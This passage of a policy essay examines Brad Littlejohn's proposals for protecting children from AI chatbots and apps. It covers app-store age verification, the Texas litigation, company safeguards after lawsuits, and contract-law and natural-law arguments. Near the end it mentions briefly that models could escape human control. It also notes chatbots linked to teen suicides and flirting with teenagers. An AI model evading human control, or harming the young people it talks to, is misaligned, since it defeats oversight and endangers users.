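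The bill has made little progress. A House subcommittee sent it to the full committee by voice vote on 11 December 2025, the last action that BillTrack50 lists. Senators Jerry Moran and Jacky Rosen introduced their version in April 2026. ACT lobbied to include it in a package of child-safety bills, but the Senate Commerce Committee approved the package without it on 5 August, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee also left out the App Store Accountability Act.

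### What companies have done since 2025

Littlejohn is open to trusting companies, but asks that they first show an interest in policing themselves, instead of "playing fast and loose until the regulatory response is imminent". This is a sensible rule of thumb, since a company that makes a promise the week before a vote may drop it the week after. But companies can hardly pass the test now, because any safeguard they add comes when a law is already in prospect. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and the House had passed a broad child-safety bill in June, according to Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026). Companies' behavior is more informative when a legal threat recedes, or in places where it never existed.

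Google's handling of age signals is a strong illustration of Littlejohn's argument. In October 2025 it published a guide to the Play Age Signals API, a new tool through which an app could learn a user's age range. Texas, Utah and Louisiana had passed laws that would require such signals. After a federal judge blocked the Texas law, Google told developers that, given the injunction, the tool it had already built would "not return live responses until further notice". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026) found that major platforms mostly offer age signals only where legislation requires them.

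Google's later conduct is harder to reconcile with his view. Feng (2026) announced in July 2026, in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play*, that the company wanted to help developers offer experiences suited to a user's age. Android Authority reported a plan to extend the signals from Brazil to Canada and Australia, and then worldwide by the end of the year. The tool would then be available in many places where no law requires it. Still, switching on a finished tool in one more country takes little effort, and developers will decide for themselves whether to use it.

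In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company launched parental controls the following month and later added age prediction. This sequence is consistent with Dean Ball's judgment that lawsuits drove these changes, and it gives little support to the idea that OpenAI acted from goodwill alone. But it does not prove that the lawsuit caused the controls, which may already have been in development.

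Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. This meant withdrawing its main product from a group of customers, a much bigger concession than adding a settings page. It too was under pressure. A mother had sued it a year earlier over her son's suicide, senators introduced a bill that month to ban AI companions for minors, and the company mentioned questions from regulators in its announcement. Its legal troubles continued after the restriction, and Pennsylvania sued it in May 2026 for allegedly passing off a chatbot as a licensed mental-health professional. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October, as Futurism reported. Legal costs, the loss of young users and competition could all have contributed, but the order of events does not show which of them mattered.

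In each of these cases, outside pressure came before the safeguard, which supports Littlejohn's doubts about companies' goodwill. They give less support to the conclusion that only a statute will work. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products while Congress was still debating, because courts and the prospect of legislation had already made inaction risky.

### Industry codes under threat of law

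This leaves room for a compromise in which legislators keep up the threat and companies write the rules. ITIF recommends a similar approach. It wants industry coalitions to build on measures such as OpenAI's age prediction and Meta's policy of barring teenagers from AI characters unless a parent approves. The coalitions' shared standards would cover warnings about emotional dependence and how a chatbot should respond when a user talks of self-harm. Makers of companions that offer emotional support would consult clinicians. ITIF fears that a vague legal duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful material on subjects such as eating disorders. But it also asks Congress to require a "child flag" that a parent could set once on a device, and that apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to honor.

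The film and video-game industries both introduced ratings when government regulation seemed close, so by Littlejohn's test neither had earned any trust. Hollywood adopted its age ratings in November 1968, months after the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling minors sexual magazines that adults could buy. The video-game industry set up its ratings board in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to impose their own system.

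The game ratings worked anyway, at least in shops. The FTC tested them by sending unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for players of 17 and over. In 2000, 85% succeeded, compared with 13% in the results published in 2013. Shops were still turning most teenagers away even though the legal threat had weakened in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. Companies can evidently keep a commitment they first made under duress after the threat weakens, and Littlejohn's condition doesn't account for that.

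Chatbots lack some of the features that helped those codes succeed. A ratings board can examine a game before it goes on sale, whereas a chatbot produces something new in every conversation. Game publishers also submitted to an outside rater, and the FTC published figures that embarrassed careless retailers. App stores have not adopted even outside rating. According to the Virginia report, app ratings, unlike film ratings, need no independent validation, and Swarztrauber describes a mother who discovered older men soliciting her 14-year-old daughter through an app that Apple had deemed appropriate for children. AI companies could accept outside testers and publish the results without waiting for a law, but the code would bind only the companies that signed it.

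## What does he want government to do, and by what right?

Littlejohn wants rules that bind every company, so he asks for laws. He must then explain why a government may regulate products that people freely choose.

### Freedom and law

Part of his answer is in his short 2025 book *Called to Freedom*. Grant Sutherland, who reviewed it for Mere Orthodoxy, reports that Littlejohn defines freedom as "the capacity to act meaningfully". On that definition, more choices do not always make a person freer. A boy with an endless supply of videos has more options than a boy with only a bicycle, but if he can't stop watching, he is less able to do anything he would later be glad to have done.

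In the book, Littlejohn distinguishes three kinds of freedom. Spiritual freedom is a person's standing before God, which he, following Luther, thinks comes through faith alone. Moral freedom is the ability to govern one's appetites. Political freedom is self-government under law. He compares moral freedom to a building in which faith is the foundation and "the walls and pillars are made of laws". A free government needs citizens who can control themselves, and good laws help form such citizens. By this reasoning, a law that keeps a 12-year-old off an addictive app removes an option now but protects the self-control the child will need as an adult.

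Littlejohn's book introduces natural law through its history of ideas. He holds that the American Founders, like John Locke before them, tied liberty to an objective moral order, and that thinkers such as John Stuart Mill later separated the two. He draws heavily on Richard Hooker, the Elizabethan theologian he studied in his Edinburgh thesis, *The Freedom of a Christian Commonwealth*. Hooker's link to the Founders is indirect. Locke quoted him sixteen times, but *Richard Hooker (1554–1600) and Natural Law*, published on NLNRAC, a website about natural law and the American constitution, distinguishes Locke's Enlightenment rationalism from Hooker's Christian rationalism.

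Hooker also taught that rulers may settle "things indifferent", matters that do not bind the conscience. Whether children should be able to open accounts alone at 16 or at 18 looks like one of these, so a legislature could choose an age without claiming that reason dictates it. In the policy papers, Littlejohn mostly writes about human nature and flourishing, or contract law, and seldom mentions natural law. Readers who reject his theology can therefore accept many of his proposals.

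His book is more cautious about the state than his policy papers. According to a critical review in Public Discourse, an online journal of ethics and politics, Littlejohn contrasts an older "politics of right", which sought the common good, with a "politics of rights" centred on autonomy. He admits that the older politics excluded women and slaves and tempted rulers towards totalitarianism, so he would pursue its moral aims through literacy, conscience and social norms rather than the state. Yet he now asks Congress to pass several laws. He can reconcile the book with laws that let parents decide, as most of his proposals for children do, but an outright ban is harder to reconcile with it.

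Other conservatives argue that natural law limits state power. The American Mind's *Common Good, Limited Government* makes this case in reply to conservatives who invoke natural law to justify a larger federal role. Even if reason shows that something is bad for people, dealing with it may be the job of families or churches. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, doubts that the country still has the shared morality that AI regulation requires. There is more agreement about children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to three in 2024, as Littlejohn notes in his 2026 brief for American Compass. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, but it died in the House. Opponents argue that officials could use it to censor speech, so people who agree that children need protection may still disagree about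 the means.

### Channelling the river

The New Atlantis essay *Stop Hacking Humans* compares markets to rivers, which follow the path of least resistance and can wash away whole communities. Its authors want policymakers to imitate the US Army Corps of Engineers, which cannot stop a river but can close off some routes and let the current cut a longer, safer one. Government would occasionally ban a line of development, but more often it would use taxes, subsidies, research grants and patents. Except in wartime, officials would generally not tell innovators what to produce.

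The essay gives two examples. President George W. Bush ended federal funding for stem-cell research that destroyed further human embryos. Shinya Yamanaka, drawing on John Gurdon's work, then made comparable stem cells from adult tissue, and the two men won a Nobel Prize. In the late 1980s, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, and manufacturers found substitutes.

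The stem-cell example is weak. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where Bush's funding rule did not apply, and Gurdon had done his decisive experiments on frogs in Britain around 1960. The rule did not produce the technique, though it may have made American laboratories more eager to adopt it. The CFC example is better, because manufacturers changed course in response to the ban. However, many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, a harm regulators had not foreseen, and governments later had to restrict them as well.

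*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, makes this difficulty its main argument against early regulation. It warns that technological forecasts are unreliable and that companies often capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and it prefers to let judges adapt existing law case by case. Littlejohn replies that obstacles and demanding standards spur innovation. The American Affairs essay *Beyond Safetyism* makes the same point in nearly the same words, citing advances in aircraft during the Second World War. But governments also bought those aircraft in enormous numbers, so the example supports public spending at least as well as regulation.

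### Age limits for AI

*Beyond Safetyism* proposes that lawmakers "age-gate" AI. A minor could use a covered product only with the consent and supervision of a parent or, in class, a teacher. Lawmakers would relax this restriction only for companies that showed their designs were suitable for children.

The essay uses mathematics software to show where the age limit would apply. A program that analyses a pupil's mistakes and generates suitable exercises would presumably be exempt. The limit would apply if the program had a tutor bot that chatted with the pupil in ordinary language. It would also cover general chatbots, image and video generators, and writing software such as Grammarly.

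This rule is broader than the reason for it. The essay attributes most of the danger to interfaces that imitate a friend, but Grammarly doesn't do that. Microsoft Word might also need a parent's consent because it now contains Copilot. The essay argues that companies should not add such features to children's software without telling parents. That is a fair complaint about Copilot, but a school still wouldn't know whether a 14-year-old may open Word. Search engines that write their own answers raise the same question. The essay leaves such marginal cases to lawmakers and regulators, though these cases could include much of the software that children use.

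One objection is that children kept away from AI will lack skills they need as adults. The essay replies that children who cannot drive still grow up to live in a society built around cars. The comparison only partly holds, because most people learn to drive in months and nobody yet knows how long it takes to learn to use AI well. Littlejohn has a better reply in American Compass' *Comment on Department of Education’s Proposed Priority and Definitions*. He expects today's systems to change so much within a decade that teaching fifth graders to use them will do little for their careers. He would teach children how AI works first and leave most hands-on practice to the upper grades, on the model of the 1990s computer lab. He also predicts that employers will increasingly value managerial and relational skills, but that forecast is uncertain too if AI is changing so quickly.

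### Downloads as contracts

Littlejohn's 2026 brief relies on contract law instead. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service, and he argues that this is a contract even when the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange. The law has long allowed minors to cancel most of their contracts, which is why banks usually want a parent's signature. He thinks a parent should likewise act as a "co-signer" whenever a child opens an account or downloads an app.

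The App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in May 2025, would apply this rule to Apple's and Google's app stores:

1. The store keeps each user's age category and links every account held by a minor to a parent's account.
2. Every app displays an age rating and clear information about what it contains.
3. The store asks the parent for consent each time the child wants to download an app or buy something inside one.

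Contract law supports Littlejohn's argument less than he suggests. A 15-year-old may buy a bicycle without permission, and the shop takes the risk that she will return it and demand her money back. The traditional rule therefore gives sellers a reason to seek a parent's consent but does not require it. Congress could require it, but that would be a new legal duty.

The act would also not cover websites. Littlejohn considers this a small gap because most web traffic comes from mobile devices and 94% of mobile use takes place in apps. But those figures come from a time when children could download apps freely, and some children would switch to a browser once they needed permission. Many schools also issue Chromebooks, which rely mainly on a browser.

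Littlejohn's proposed reform of COPPA, the children's privacy law, would close much of this gap. Companies would need a parent's consent to collect data from anyone under 16, or ideally under 18, instead of under 13. He would also apply a "constructive knowledge" standard, which treats a company as knowing what it reasonably should have known about a user's age. AI companies that train on children's data would have to comply too. He criticises the House's current reform bill because it keeps the "actual knowledge" standard and lets children consent for themselves at 13.

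Raising the age to 18 would create a problem that the brief doesn't address. A 17-year-old with a violent father might need his permission to open an account on a service where she could ask for help.

### Free speech and the Texas case

Age limits on speech can be challenged under the First Amendment. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

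*Beyond Safetyism* takes the ruling as broad support for age checks that protect children online. The brief Littlejohn signed is more careful, accepting that states clearly have the power to keep pornography from minors but saying that their authority over other material is disputed. That other material includes most of what a chatbot writes. The brief also quotes Justice Thomas's view that the founding generation understood free speech to include no right to address minors without going through their parents. But Thomas wrote that in his dissent from the 2011 ruling against California's video-game law.

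Littlejohn hopes to avoid this problem by regulating the contract rather than the content. Texas has tested the idea with its own version of the App Store Accountability Act, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it on 23 December 2025, though Littlejohn's brief gives the date as January. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that Pitman compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy a book.

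Littlejohn objects that Judge Pitman hardly considered the commercial argument. Pitman called the law a restriction on content partly because it exempted certain apps, including some that give access to public services. The federal bill has no such exemptions. Texas also relied on the commercial argument in its appeal. MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, saying that the law lets parents review "commercial transactions" between their children and companies.

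Littlejohn predicted that Texas would probably win on appeal, and so far the courts have gone its way. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let the state enforce the law from late May 2026. On 4 June it ruled that Texas was likely to win and kept the law in force during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without giving reasons. The Fifth Circuit was due to hear the appeal in early August. None of these orders settles whether the law is constitutional, as Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive* notes of the June ruling. The group had opposed the law on grounds of privacy and limited government.

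Pitman's comparison remains a serious problem for the contract theory, because a bookstore makes a contract with a minor every time it sells her a novel. If that were enough to justify regulation, a state could require a parent's consent for each book. Littlejohn could answer that a bookstore does not keep collecting data about the reader. But that answer would justify a rule only for apps that collect data, and the App Store Accountability Act covers every app in the store.

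### Privacy

App stores must check the ages of adults too in order to find out which users are children. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is one of the groups challenging the Texas law, and its president, Matt Schruers, says people should not have to surrender personal data to use the internet. In its *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) to the Supreme Court, CCIA argued that its members already protect children with parental controls and age ratings.

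Littlejohn replies that the stores can usually tell a user's age from data they already hold, such as credit cards and email addresses. When they can't, users could prove their age through an outside service. Some of these services use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a person show she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. To show that such methods exist, he cites a list of 15 kinds of age check from the Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell them.

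The methods exist, but neither the list nor the technology guarantees that stores will choose the most private option. Parental consent is also harder to verify than age, because a zero-knowledge proof of age can show that an adult approved a download but not that the adult is the child's parent. To confirm that, a store would need more information about the family, and Littlejohn's brief doesn't say how much.

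### AI in schools

The government's authority is easiest to defend where the government is paying for the product. In his American Compass paper *Teaching to the Tech*, Littlejohn proposes that companies obtain federal certification before they use federal funds to supply AI to school districts. A working group of researchers, teachers, parents' advocates, technologists and child development experts would turn his twelve principles into detailed standards. Congress would then write the standards into law and add regular audits, product liability rules and protection for teachers who report problems.

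Under some of the principles, teachers rather than administrators would decide whether to use a tool, and parents could, within reason, withdraw their children from it. Others concern the design of educational software, which would keep pupils on task, as exam software does, and would sound like a machine. It would also ask more questions than it answered. Littlejohn imagines a writing tutor that tells a pupil it has found 25 mistakes and prompts her to find and correct them.

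Littlejohn wants agencies to fund long-term studies of how AI affects learning, and in his comment to the Education Department he urged it to gather evidence before promoting AI in schools. But such studies take years, and until they are finished, a certificate could show only that a product met the design rules, not that children learned from it. Certification would also have limited reach, because the federal government provides only about a tenth of public-school funding and districts could buy uncertified products with state or local money. The risk of regulatory capture is greater here than in his other proposals, since large companies can more easily afford audits and would have good reason to influence the standards.

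### Section 230

*Stop Hacking Humans* also calls for reform of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from much liability for what others post. Its authors regard the provision as a subsidy because investors prefer industries that are safe from lawsuits, and so put money into apps that might otherwise have to pay for the harm they cause. They say Congress meant to help a young industry, and that courts have since broadened the provision to protect some of the richest companies in the world.

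The essay doesn't say what should replace the current rule. If platforms were liable for everything their users posted, they would probably delete a lot of lawful speech. A narrower reform would make them liable only for their own choices, such as which videos to recommend. An appeals court took a step toward this in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Littlejohn's brief cites, when it let a mother sue over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter. The girl died attempting the stunt they showed.

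Section 230 can also override state laws that protect children. Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026) reports that a divided panel applied it in July to a different Texas law, which requires companies to monitor and filter what minors see. The full court has agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. Reforming Section 230 might change less for chatbots. They write their own replies, so its protection for content supplied by others may not cover them.

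### Competition with China

Opponents of regulation often warn that it will help China win the race for advanced AI. *Beyond Safetyism* answers that the race depends on what AI can do for science, industry and defence, none of which requires a chatbot that flirts with teenagers. This argument is persuasive for an age limit, which would leave laboratories free to build more capable models.

Littlejohn also claims in the essay that the vast majority of Chinese AI research concerns robotics and industrial uses. He gives no source, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make general-purpose chatbots too. He makes a better point in his paper on schools, where he cites a CNBC report that China restricts schoolchildren's use of AI. If so, American limits on children's use would not obviously put the United States at a disadvantage.

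The essay also predicts that companies will turn to addictive products to pay for their data centres, yet it expects that losing young users will hardly slow them down. These claims are in tension, because if children bring in significant revenue, an age limit will reduce the money available for research, and if they bring in little, companies have less reason to exploit them. The essay partly addresses this by saying that if innovation really depends on "compulsive young users", the country needs another way to pay for it.

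### Why children come first

*Beyond Safetyism* leaves aside the largest fears about AI. It says that age limits would do nothing about models that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, or mass unemployment. It does not dismiss these dangers, but argues that politicians struggle to act on threats voters have never experienced, especially after a pandemic that many Americans think officials exaggerated. The essay recommends starting with harms to children that are already visible, so that lawmakers gain experience before they face the larger problems.

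By late 2026, warnings about advanced AI had more political force than the essay expected. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Doescher (2026) complained that Democrats had lined up behind the heads of the leading AI companies, who were asking Washington to regulate the industry and slow development. The concern extended beyond Democrats. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) called the need for a political response increasingly urgent. Hallas thought Trump was heading for a fight with Congress and industry leaders by dismissing such concerns.

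Child safety has still proved the easier cause. The House passed a child-safety bill in June 2026, the same month that House Democrats rejected the draft bill to audit the largest AI developers. But a narrow focus on children lets politicians concede that one issue and resist regulation of everything else. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Trump's March 2026 plan in similar terms, as combining nods to child safety with rapid development and the pre-emption of state laws. Starting with children also assumes there will be time to deal with the larger dangers later.

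Littlejohn's 2026 brief deals only with children and does not discuss superintelligence. In September 2025 he wrote that people "still (for now)" have the power to steer AI, implying that they could lose it, but none of the brief's proposals is meant to prevent that. He may take the question further in a book he is preparing for Basic Books. Ad Fontes, the Davenant Institute's journal, describes the book as a conservative political economy of digital technology.
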